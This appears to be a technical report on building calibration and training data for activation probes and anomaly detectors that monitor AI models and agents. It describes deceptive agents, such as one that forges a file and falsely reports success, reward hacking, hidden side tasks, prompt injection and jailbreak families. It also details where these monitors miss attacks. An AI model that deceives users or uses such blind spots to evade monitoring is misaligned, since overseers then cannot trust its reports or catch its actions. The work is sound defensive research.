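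Refusals can also make a monitor worse at detecting attacks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, then tested them on indirectly worded harmful requests. A linear probe caught 67% of the requests that Gemma-4-31B refused but only 21% of those it answered, which are the ones that matter. If every dangerous training example ends in a refusal and every harmless one in an answer, a probe that reads the response could separate the two perfectly by detecting refusals. The training data therefore need harmless requests that the model refuses and dangerous ones that it answers.

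### Length and turns in the Gemini probe study

Google DeepMind's Gemini study from January 2026 has the clearest evidence on length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless training data combined short prompts from ordinary traffic and from Gemini's own training data, short security questions that resemble attacks, and synthetic multi-turn conversations that discuss security without becoming malicious. The dangerous examples were short attacks and conversations that escalate into attacks.

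The thresholds were set on short prompts only, but the test included long prompts made by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention (learns which tokens to weight) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
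| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned patterns | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, taking the highest | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |

The linear probe failed because averaging hid the attacks. Taking the highest score instead can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by accident. A threshold that suits short prompts is therefore too low for long ones. The probe that flagged 82% of harmless long prompts flagged only about 1% of the short, ordinary ones, so this problem would not have shown up in calibration data without long prompts.

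Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. When the training data contained only short prompts, replacing the linear probe with one that applies attention within windows cut the weighted error from 6.18% to 2.64%. Adding long prompts to the ordinary attention probe's training data reduced its error to 2.38%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe with windows still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

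Long prompts are much easier to include in calibration data than in training data, because training passes over a huge store of activations many times, while calibration needs one score per prompt. An operator who lacks the resources to train on million-token prompts can still check whether the threshold holds for them.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a harmless case that shares its topic or surface features with dangerous ones. For example, a security engineer fixes a flaw, a novelist writes dialogue for a liar, or an agent deletes a database because its owner asked it to. The Gemini study's hard negatives include a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

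A small calculation shows why a probe needs hard negatives. Suppose each text has a topic feature, equal to 3 if the text is about hacking and 0 otherwise, and a behaviour feature, equal to 1 if it asks for help with an attack and 0 otherwise. Without hard negatives, every dangerous text is (3, 1) and every harmless text is (0, 0). Many pairs of weights separate the two groups, but training normally penalises large weights, and the smallest pair that scores dangerous texts 1 and harmless ones 0 is (0.3, 0.1). The Equifax question, at (3, 0), then scores 0.9, almost as high as the dangerous texts. Once the training data include (3, 0) with the label "harmless", the only weights that fit exactly are (0, 1), so the topic no longer affects the score.

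Similarly, if the topic feature is 0 throughout the reference data, an anomaly detector will treat any text about hacking as abnormal, whatever its purpose.

The same thing happens in real models. In an example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a freshly trained harm probe gave a harmless completion a moderate average score of 0.37, with its highest scores on the word "bomb". A monitor that averages token scores might pass this completion, but the result from one that uses only the highest score would depend almost entirely on that word. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, cite a similar result for a deception probe, which fired on conversations about deception even when the model's answer was honest.

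Training a probe on hard negatives does not eliminate false alarms on them. The Gemini probe with windows was trained on both short and multi-turn hard negatives, but in the test it still flagged 6.7% of the short ones and 11.5% of the multi-turn ones, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Kramár and colleagues gave these false alarms a low weight, which would not suit a company that sells security tools, because hard negatives could be most of its traffic.

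Poorly matched hard negatives can make a classifier worse. Karne trained a text classifier on harmful requests in three degrees of directness, with ordinary prompts as the harmless examples. The classifier then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, apparently because indirect wording had appeared only under the harmful label. Using harmless requests written in the same three degrees of directness reduced this to 1.1%. Karne also trained a version on the harmful requests in their original wording. Adding 1,350 harmless prompts to its training data, from a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse unnecessarily, reduced its detection of the harmful requests that the model answers from 42% to 4%. The added prompts were mostly indirect, so the classifier had learned that indirect wording was safe. These experiments used classifiers that read text, but a probe can learn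 similar shortcuts. Each style should therefore appear under both labels.

Setting a threshold also takes more than one type of hard negative. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* compares a threshold set only on harmless prompts with alarming words with one set on a wider pool. At the first threshold, a probe flagged a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science because the user had wrapped it in a fake system upgrade of the kind found in jailbreaks. The probe did not flag the question at the threshold set on the wider pool.

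### Tool outputs and position in a run

Unlike a single prompt, an agent run includes files and web pages that strangers wrote, and it grows with every tool call. Kale and Vishwanath studied how these differences affect probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking.

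Researchers usually train such probes only on attacked runs, labelling the moments just after the agent reads the planted text as dangerous and all other moments as harmless. Kale and Vishwanath showed that a classifier can pass the usual test without using the model's activations. Their classifier used seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new tasks in familiar applications. With only four numbers describing position, it reached 0.80 to 0.86.

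The researchers compared each attack with three harmless versions of the same moment to test whether probes relied on the same cues. The "clean twin" came from a run of the same task without the attack. The "look-alike" had the attack's formatting but contained a harmless notice. The third contained an ordinary instruction for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions.

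Adding clean twins, look-alikes and attacks in plain text to the training data, and changing the classifier, reduced these rates to 17%, 11% and 33%. With the new classifier, adding clean twins cut the false alarm rate on other clean twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the runs cut it only to 45%. A random sample of harmless turns is therefore a poor substitute for harmless turns from the points where attacks occur.

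The default threshold exaggerates the practical problem. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes and the improved probe flagged 2%. In new applications, where the researchers set the threshold on each application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that fooled the agent and the improved probe caught 74%. The evidence for matched examples is therefore strongest for monitors used in the applications they were trained on. All the runs used one system prompt, so the study cannot show how much the system prompt matters.

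Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found similar shortcuts in an agent that works from screenshots. A probe separated clean screens from screens with a malicious banner almost perfectly, but it could not reliably tell the malicious banner from one containing gibberish of the same length. For attacks hidden in text, a classifier using only step number, run length and prompt length reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. That classifier had an unfair advantage because its inputs revealed how much longer each attacked prompt was than its clean version. The test also contained only 20 runs, and the researchers replayed recorded actions instead of letting the agent act. The matched harmless banner is still a good control to specify for any agent that looks at screens.

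The harmless examples should include errors and retries too. An agent has more opportunity to mislead its user after something has gone wrong, but if failed tool calls appear only in the dangerous examples, a probe may learn to detect the failures rather than the dangerous behaviour.

### What should count as a neutral turn?

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of 477 tasks in simulated everyday applications, gives many examples of agents in this position. Each task puts some pressure on the agent, such as a broken file or a notice that threatens the agent's future use, and has a matching version without the pressure. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable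 label. The honest run is a nearly ideal hard negative because it has the same task and the same failure as the deceptive run, but an honest report.

A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of its tool calls and labelled misleading reports as falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out something important) or equivocation (evasive wording). The researchers ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe for each label on that model's activations. They scored each transcript by its highest token score.

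The falsification test had 37 positive trajectories from Gemini models and 295 negative ones, and the probe's AUROC was 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 21 of the 37 falsifying trajectories (56.8%). It caught 7 (18.9%) at the 1% threshold and all 37 at the 5% threshold. An alarm for any of the three kinds of deception caught 35.9% of deceptive trajectories at 2% and 17.9% at 1%.

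These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a neutral turn is, and the paper's main text does not define it. The false alarms are also per turn, while the detections are per trajectory. The benchmark's trajectories average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, with a chance p at each of n turns, a harmless run would set off at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

a relation that Gao applies to agent monitors. With 16 turns, this comes to 28% of harmless runs at a 2% rate per turn and 15% at 1%. False alarms in one run probably tend to occur together, which would lower these figures. But an operator who reviews whole runs should not read "2% FPR" as two runs in a hundred.

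The mixture of turns matters just as much. Suppose a run has 15 turns of routine tool calls and then a final report, and the probe never fires on the routine turns. The probe could then flag 32% of honest final reports and still have a rate of only 2% over all turns. The average would look good because most turns gave the agent little chance to deceive anyone.

"Neutral" could mean every turn of a run without the pressure, every turn before a deceptive report, or every turn of a run the auditor judged honest. Turns from runs without the pressure are easy to collect, but a monitor whose threshold was set on them may flag an honest agent that has just received a threatening notice. Turns before a deceptive report may be contaminated, because the agent could have decided to mislead the user before writing anything false. Honest runs under pressure are the most useful, as long as someone has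 checked that the reports are honest.

A practical calibration set would include every kind of harmless turn on which the monitor may raise an alarm, in particular turns where the agent had a reason and an opportunity to misbehave but did not. The operator should report false alarms separately for routine actions, honest reports of success and honest reports of failure. If an alarm stops the whole run, calibration should also use whole-run scores. Even when the units match, the false-alarm rate can exceed the budget. In one of Gao's AgentDojo tests, which scored each case by its highest-scoring attempt, monitors with a 10% false-alarm budget flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of cases in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

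### Text the model wrote and text it only read

The AgentDecept probes read GLM's activations while it processed text that Gemini had written. Researchers call this off-policy data, as opposed to on-policy data, which the monitored model wrote itself. The distinction matters little for a monitor that looks only at prompts, since the model never writes those, but it matters more for detecting deception or sabotage in a model's own output. GLM may represent the fact that a report contradicts an earlier tool result, as a careful reader might, but that does not show whether Gemini's activations represented the contradiction when it wrote the report.

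Off-policy text can also create a new shortcut. When a developer has no genuine examples of sabotage, people or other models have to write them, and the monitored model might be very unlikely to produce the same text. If the monitored model wrote all the harmless examples, a probe can separate the classes by detecting unfamiliar writing. As with style, the same people or models that write the sabotage examples should also write harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for part of their training data by having Gemini 3.8 Flash write honest counterparts to its deceptive dialogues.

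*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tested the effect of replacing web text with the monitored model's own reasoning in one of the tasks used to train an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Averaged over three training runs, the oracle's chance-adjusted score on a benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.274. This gain is modest, and it may not carry over to probes, which are a related but different tool.

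Cooney and colleagues compared two lie detectors trained on different kinds of data. The first, called the Apollo probe after the organisation that developed it, was trained on fixed true and false statements placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive. The second was trained on conversations in which the model itself answers a question, honestly or not, and then says whether it lied. The researchers tested both on models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly passed, was 0.52 for the Apollo probe and 0.65 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. Training on the model's own lies and asking "did you lie?" may each have helped, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

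Synthetic examples can still produce a usable monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% FPR. The best language model in the comparison caught only 55%, so the synthetic training data doesn't fully explain the probe's misses. Harmless on-policy text is plentiful, which makes the choice easier for a trusted set than for dangerous examples. Calibration data for an output monitor should consist of such text, and the reference data should include off-policy text only where a matching dangerous example requires it.

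### Deception probes and ordinary instructions

Researchers have often set thresholds for deception probes on Alpaca, a collection of short, everyday instructions with responses. The Apollo probe's developers chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of those responses and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code calculated the threshold incorrectly. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all responses. With the threshold based on each response's average score, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

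Response length may explain why such a small change mattered so much. An average over a few tokens can easily be extreme, but short responses contribute few of the tokens in a pool. If a few very short responses had high averages, they would raise a threshold set on response averages and hardly affect one set on individual token scores. Whatever the cause, the calibration has to use the same score as the alarm.

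Even from a correct threshold on Alpaca, we learn only how often the probe flags ordinary answers, not how often it would flag an honest agent reporting a failed task, an actor's lines in a play, or a truthful answer to a question about hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues included some cases of this last type. For example, they asked a model that hides its belief about the user's gender whether it knew the user's age, which it had no reason to lie about. Such questions make good calibration data for a lie detector because they share the subject and form of the questions that prompt a lie.

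The Apollo probe could have done poorly on those trained models even if Alpaca was the right choice. Its median AUROC there was 0.75. If the scores of honest and dishonest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged exactly 1% of honest answers would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.54. Weak separation and the 1% limit would then explain most of the drop from the probe's score of 0.85 on prompted lies, whichever harmless data was used to set the threshold.

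### An illustrative specification for a coding agent

Suppose an operator wants to detect when a coding agent deliberately exceeds its authority, for instance by deleting data it was told to keep or disabling a security check. The monitor scores each turn just before the agent acts. The following specification is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from a real product.

| Harmless turn | Share of reference data | Share of calibration data |
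|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching code | 10% | 25% |
| Writing and editing code | 15% | 29% |
| Running tests and builds that succeed | 8% | 15% |
| Handling errors, failed tests and retries | 12% | 15% |
| Reporting to the user, including honest reports of failure | 10% | 8% |
| Refusing, or asking for permission | 5% | 2% |
| Authorised deletions and permission changes | 12% | 2% |
| Authorised security work, such as reproducing and fixing a flaw | 12% | 2% |
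| Reading files that contain harmless instructions | 8% | 1% |
| Working on stories, documents or test data about sabotage | 8% | 1% |

The last four rows are hard negatives. They make up 40% of the reference data, to train the score to ignore the topic, but only 6% of the calibration data, which matches the traffic the operator expects. Using the reference mixture for both would leave much of the false-alarm budget unused. If all the false alarms came from hard negatives, a 1% budget on that mixture would let the monitor flag 2.5% of them. In real traffic that would be only 0.15% of turns, and the needlessly high threshold would cause the monitor to miss attacks.

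When the set matches the traffic, rare cases hardly affect the overall FPR. Flagging 15% of authorised deletions, for example, would add only 0.3 percentage points. The operator should therefore measure the FPR for each row and set a limit for the rows where false alarms would do the most damage.

Other features cut across the rows:

| Feature | Values and shares, in both parts of the set |
|---|---|
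| Position in the run | Turns 1–10: 35%; turns 11–50: 40%; later turns: 25% |
| Length of the text so far | Under 10,000 tokens: 30%; 10,000–100,000: 45%; longer: 25% |
| User's language | English: 70%; other languages: 30% |
| System prompt | Operator's default: 50%; customers' own: 50% |

The current model should generate all the calibration runs, using the chat template and tools it will have in deployment. The set should include runs with messy typing and runs in which the agent has condensed its earlier history. For a probe, each hard negative in the reference data also needs a dangerous counterpart that differs as little as possible. For example, an authorised deletion can be paired with the same command at the same turn after the user has said to keep the data.

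There is no need to discard harmless examples to balance the set, even if they far outnumber dangerous ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes on spam and honesty and found that, with extremely few positive examples, training with many negative ones generally worked better than using equal numbers.

Crossing the ten kinds of turn with all the values in the second table gives 360 combinations, too many for most operators to cover well. Operators should start with the combinations whose absence could let the monitor rely on a shortcut. If every authorised deletion in the set comes from the first ten turns of an English conversation, the monitor may flag an authorised deletion on turn 80 of a Portuguese conversation because of its position or language.

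## Does a broader set make a better monitor?

Calibration data that cover more kinds of harmless work give a better threshold, as long as the mix still resembles the monitor's real traffic. Choosing how much to include is harder for an anomaly detector's reference data, because the detector treats whatever the operator adds as normal. It may then miss a dangerous state it would previously have flagged. If the operator adds too little, though, the detector flags harmless work merely because it is unfamiliar.

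### A worked example with two kinds of work

Suppose a single number summarises each activation. It averages 0 in harmless chats and 6 in harmless agent work, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A dangerous state lies at 3. The table gives the scores of several states, in standard deviations from the mean, for three ways of building the reference. The last row gives the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless cases each reference covers.

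| State | Chats only | One Gaussian for both | Nearer of two separate references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chat (0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dangerous state (3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Typical agent work (6) | 6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| State far from both (12) | 12 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Threshold for a 1% budget | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The chat-only reference catches the dangerous state but gives ordinary agent work twice its score, so nearly every agent turn raises an alarm.

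Adding an equal amount of agent work and fitting one Gaussian to all the data stops those false alarms. The combined mean is 3 and the combined variance is 10. The spread within each kind of work contributes 1, and the distance of 3 between each kind's mean and the combined mean contributes 9. The standard deviation is about 3.2. The dangerous state is now exactly at the mean and scores 0, lower than any harmless case. The monitor's AUROC is 0, and no choice of calibration data can fix that, because a threshold low enough to flag the dangerous state would flag every harmless case too.

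With a separate reference for each kind of work, the dangerous state is three standard deviations from both means and raises an alarm, but only narrowly. Lowering the allowed false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the threshold to 3.1. No state between the two means is more than 3 standard deviations from the nearer one, so the monitor would then miss any dangerous state between them.

Pooling does less damage when contexts resemble each other. If the two means were only 1 apart, the combined standard deviation would be 1.12, and separate references would gain almost nothing. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and pooling stretches the covariance only along the directions in which the contexts' means differ. Ten contexts can differ in at most nine independent directions, and pooling doesn't change how the detector measures deviations in the rest. Pooling can still weaken detection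 if the dangerous behaviour shifts activations along those nine.

The same thing happens in published experiments on simpler data. *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* (2022) describes a synthetic test with anomalies placed between clusters of normal points. A standard one-class classifier drew a single envelope round all the clusters and the anomalies. A single centre can also fail in the opposite way. *Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a case with three normal clusters, where a detector that learned only one typical point gave high anomaly scores to normal points far from that point.

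### How much can breadth cost?

The clearest measurement comes from image recognition, where *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) trained classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 kinds of object and tested whether low confidence revealed images of anything else. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images detected fell from about 83% with 50 kinds to 23% with 1,000. Telling the kinds apart also became harder as their number grew, so the wider definition of normal may not explain the whole drop.

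Huang and Li recovered much of the loss by sorting the 1,000 kinds into eight broad groups, such as animals and plants. They trained the classifier to predict, for each group, whether an image belonged to none of its members, and counted an image as unfamiliar if it fitted no group. Detection with all 1,000 kinds rose to 60%. The detector still covered every kind of object, so a broad set does not require a single definition of normal.

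Nobody has run the equivalent experiment at that scale on a language model's activations. The closest work is a series of tests in which researchers kept the same jailbreak detector but changed the examples it compares prompts with.

### Swapping a detector's reference examples

MTK, the jailbreak detector that Tehabsim and colleagues studied most closely, uses 1,600 example prompts, or anchors, half benign and half malicious. The benign half contains 600 curated instructions and 200 harmless prompts that are hard to tell from harmful ones.

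At each layer, MTK sorts the anchors by their distance from a new prompt and looks at the k nearest benign ones. If mⱼ is the number of malicious anchors that rank ahead of the j-th nearest benign anchor, the layer's feature is

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ,

which is the average position of those benign anchors in the full ranking. Take k = 3 and suppose the nearest anchors are benign, malicious, benign, benign. The benign ones hold positions 1, 3 and 4, and r is 2.67. Two more malicious anchors at the front would raise it to 4.67. An anomaly detection algorithm then checks whether the sequence of r values across the layers looks unusual for a benign prompt. An unusually low value can count as strange just as a high one can.

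Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious anchors with prompts modelled on one family of jailbreaks, which appends a constructed string to a request. None of the replacements appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same anchors with ordinary malicious prompts from the original source. After each change, they refitted the detector and reset its threshold to a 5% budget. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate for the targeted family, then the mean for the other eleven families, averaged over three sets of anchors.

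| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary malicious prompts | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| Prompts shaped like the attack | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3, replacing an eighth of the anchors raised detection of the targeted family from almost none to all, and lowered detection of the other families by about six percentage points. The control rules out replacement alone as the cause. On Llama-2, ordinary replacements lowered detection of the other families just as much, so the results there are not evidence of a trade-off between families. On Mistral, the swap made the targeted family slightly harder to detect and cut detection of the others from 47% to under 10%.

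This is partly because, on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, the targeted jailbreaks had fewer malicious anchors near them than benign prompts did, and the new anchors filled that gap. On Mistral, the jailbreaks already had more than the benign prompts. Mistral may also be unusual because the released version of MTK compares new prompts and anchors at slightly different layers of that model.

These experiments show that changing a detector's reference examples can change which attacks it catches. They varied the malicious anchors, which lie outside the trusted set, so they do not measure the effect of adding harmless examples. Even so, an operator who widens the trusted set to fix one kind of false alarm should retest every kind of attack, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

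Chance can matter as much as design. Redrawing the anchors at random moved Mistral's detection of the same family anywhere from none to all. Across 50 complete runs with different random seeds, the average AUROC barely changed, yet every run left at least one sizeable attack family with a detection rate below 20%. The released seeds were lucky, ranking first of about 50 by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the variation between sets of anchors did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, so the anchors are not always the main source of instability.

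They also found that three malformed entries in the source of malicious prompts improved MTK's ranking of targeted jailbreaks on Llama-2. The more of these entries a random draw included, the better the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws. Replacing them with ordinary prompts lowered the AUROC, while replacing other anchors changed it much less. The entries hardly affected detection at the 5% threshold. Still, a few formatting errors among 1,600 examples had made a detector look better than it was, and someone reading through the anchors could have found them.

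### A reference for each context

The most direct remedy for the problem in the worked example is to keep a separate mean and covariance for each context, such as chat, coding and web browsing. The detector can then compare a case with every context's reference and keep the smallest distance, or the operator can assign the case to a context and compare it only with that reference. If an agent's activations drift to 0, the typical value for chats, the smallest-distance rule gives a score of 0, while comparing it only with the agent's assigned context gives a score of 6.

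Assigning inputs to contexts creates its own errors. If the operator mistakes 1% of harmless agent runs for chats, those runs will score about 6 and use up a 1% budget by themselves. Deliberate misassignment would be worse. If the system infers the context from the text, a user or the agent might get a request judged by a more permissive reference by calling it fiction. It is safer to assign contexts using facts that the operator controls, such as which product made the call and which tools were available.

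Adding contexts also splits the data into smaller groups. With ten contexts of 1,000 examples each, we could not use a separate covariance matrix for each context, because a matrix estimated from 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions has no inverse. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual compromise, a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance. This assumes that activations vary in the same way in every context. Even then, small contexts remain a problem. If activations are normally distributed, error in a mean estimated from n examples adds about 4,096/n to the average squared distance of new cases. This adds about 4 for a context with 1,000 examples and 82 for one with 50, so harmless work in the smaller context would look systematically more suspicious.

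A less demanding option is to keep one reference but set a separate threshold for each context. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that a single threshold spread false alarms very unevenly across image classes, while separate thresholds kept the rate near 5% even when the mix of classes changed. False alarms were also uneven across agent tasks in Gao's AgentDojo test. At the 5% budget, a comparison monitor that read text had an overall false-alarm rate of 2.7%, but its only two false alarms came from the Slack tasks, where the rate was 14%.

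Separate thresholds cannot help the monitor catch the dangerous state at 3, which still scores 0 under the pooled Gaussian. Each threshold also needs its own data. Gao calculates that certifying a threshold takes at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget. His AgentDojo calibration set had 100 harmless cases for four applications, an average of 25 each, which is below both minimums.

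An operator with labelled examples can instead give the context to a probe as an extra input. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, did this for an agent in a text game that offered ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. They predicted the agent's next action from an activation score for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), the model's uncertainty about its next word, and facts about the situation. For bad actions in general, the activation score alone improved average precision over the base rate by 0.020, and adding the other inputs raised this gain to 0.164. For explicit cheating, adding them raised the gain only from 0.109 to 0.111.

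Uncertainty alone had already gained 0.102 on bad actions, so context cannot account for most of the improvement. The design also limits context's effect. Wilhelm and Kao used a logistic regression that adds the context terms to the activation terms, which amounts to changing the threshold between situations. This regression cannot make the same activation pattern suspicious in one context and normal in another. An operator would need separate probes, or one that can learn interactions, to do that.

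### When nobody has labelled the contexts

A mixture model finds clusters in the reference data without labels. It models the data as a weighted sum of several Gaussians and scores a new activation by how improbable it is under that sum. In the worked example, a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians makes the dangerous state at 3 about 45 times less probable than a typical chat.

Someone still has to choose the number of clusters, and *Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* found that this choice strongly affected performance on real datasets. If there are too few clusters, a rare kind of work merges into a common one, and if there are too many, a handful of undetected bad runs might get their own cluster and be treated as normal. The clusters may also follow differences in language or formatting, which may not matter for safety.

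Nearest-neighbour scores do not use clusters. The detector stores the reference activations and measures the distance from a new activation to, say, the fiftieth closest. In the worked example, with 1,000 chats and 1,000 agent turns, that distance is about 0.06 for a typical chat and about 1.0 for the dangerous state. Storage and computation grow with the size of the set. Storing 10,000 activations from one layer takes 41 million numbers, and a simple implementation compares each new activation with all of them.

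On images, *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported that a neighbour-based score did much better than a specially trained network when the normal data mixed many unlabelled classes. The gains on language models are smaller. In Johnston and colleagues' tests on quirky models, the local outlier factor, a neighbour-based score, averaged an AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral activations and 0.762 on Llama activations, against 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. But they fitted each detector to a single task, where the harmless data were fairly uniform. A neighbour-based score should help most when one reference set covers many tasks, which they did not test.

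### Subtracting what every context shares

The one-dimensional example makes separate references look more effective than they would be in high-dimensional activation space. If activations are normally distributed in 4,096 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a harmless case averages about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A deviation of three standard deviations along one direction adds only 9 to that total, so the detector would almost certainly miss it among the ordinary variation in the other 4,095 dimensions.

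Ren and colleagues' fix is to subtract a background score. They fit one Gaussian to all the normal data, ignoring the classes, and compute for each class k

relative score = Dₖ(x)² − D₀(x)²,

where Dₖ is the distance from class k and D₀ the distance from the background. The smallest value over the classes is the anomaly score. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute almost equally to both terms and cancel. In the worked example, the dangerous state scores 9 − 0 = 9 and a typical chat 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The pooled Gaussian, which was useless as a detector, becomes useful as something to subtract.

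In a simulation where anomalies differed from normal data in only one dimension, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.00. On a test of whether a user's request matched any known intent, it raised a pretrained language model's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the known intents, the plain distance scored 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They suspect that fine-tuning removes the uninformative variation that the subtraction is meant to cancel.

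A general-purpose model has had no such tuning for an operator's contexts, which ought to favour the relative score, but the limited evidence favours the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version of the relative score in preliminary experiments, found that it did worse, as Mallen and colleagues had, and dropped it. Each detector covered only one task, so there may have been little shared variation between contexts for the relative score to remove. An operator would have to test both scores on its own contexts.

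### Do probes gain from breadth?

A probe also learns from dangerous examples, so adding harmless ones doesn't automatically make more of the space count as normal. It can still have the gap problem. If its only input is the single number in the worked example, any rule that flags everything above a threshold will flag 6 if it flags 3. With more dimensions, there may be a direction that separates the dangerous state from both kinds of harmless work, and a nonlinear probe doesn't need such a direction.

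The strongest evidence for large, varied training sets comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, including ordinary chats, deception games and misreported tool results, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. They tested probes trained on this set on agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. On BashArena, one of the two benchmarks, a probe that combined several layers and tokens had a 1% false-alarm rate and caught between 66% and 92% of the steps after the side task began, including the first, depending on the agent. The researchers set the threshold for that false-alarm rate using the test's own harmless steps, which an operator could not do in advance.

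Performance on the other benchmark, SHADE-Arena, kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. The smaller sets drew equally on all 28 families, so this shows the value of more examples at a given breadth, but not how much the variety contributed.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for specialised probes. They trained each probe on simple facts under a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive in a particular way, such as concealing something or exaggerating. Across ten datasets, a probe with generic instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice in hindsight, using each probe's results on the same dataset. In a fairer test, where they knew the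 type of deception beforehand, the matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of 16 synthetic datasets.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Natarajan and colleagues compared only narrow probes with one another, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one probe on many types of deception at once. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the kind of variety matters, since the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance and the subject of the facts explained 2.5%. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that adding just four writing styles to the training data improved probes' performance on styles outside it, but its results across different domains favoured several probes over one. A sensible starting point is to vary style and subject within each probe's training data and to consider separate probes for different kinds of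 danger.

Separate probes have to share one limit on false alarms. If an operator runs five probes and reviews a case whenever any of them fires, a 1% false-alarm rate for each could mean alarms on up to 5% of harmless cases. To guarantee a total of at most 1% however the alarms overlap, each probe would be limited to 0.2%, and its threshold would then depend on the top two scores in every thousand harmless examples.

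## How many examples are needed, and what counts as one?

An operator with a 1% false-positive budget might set the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores. If the examples are independent, thresholds set this way would flag about 1% of harmless traffic on average over many sets of 1,000, but about 46% of those sets would give a true false-positive rate above 1%. The operator has only one set, and its highest scores may be unusually low by luck, which would make the threshold too low.

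Tong, Feng and Li (2016) found the same thing in a simulation reported in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 datasets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold that met a 5% budget on that dataset. Only about half of these thresholds met the budget on the population the data came from. Meeting a budget reliably requires a safety margin, which must be larger for small sets.

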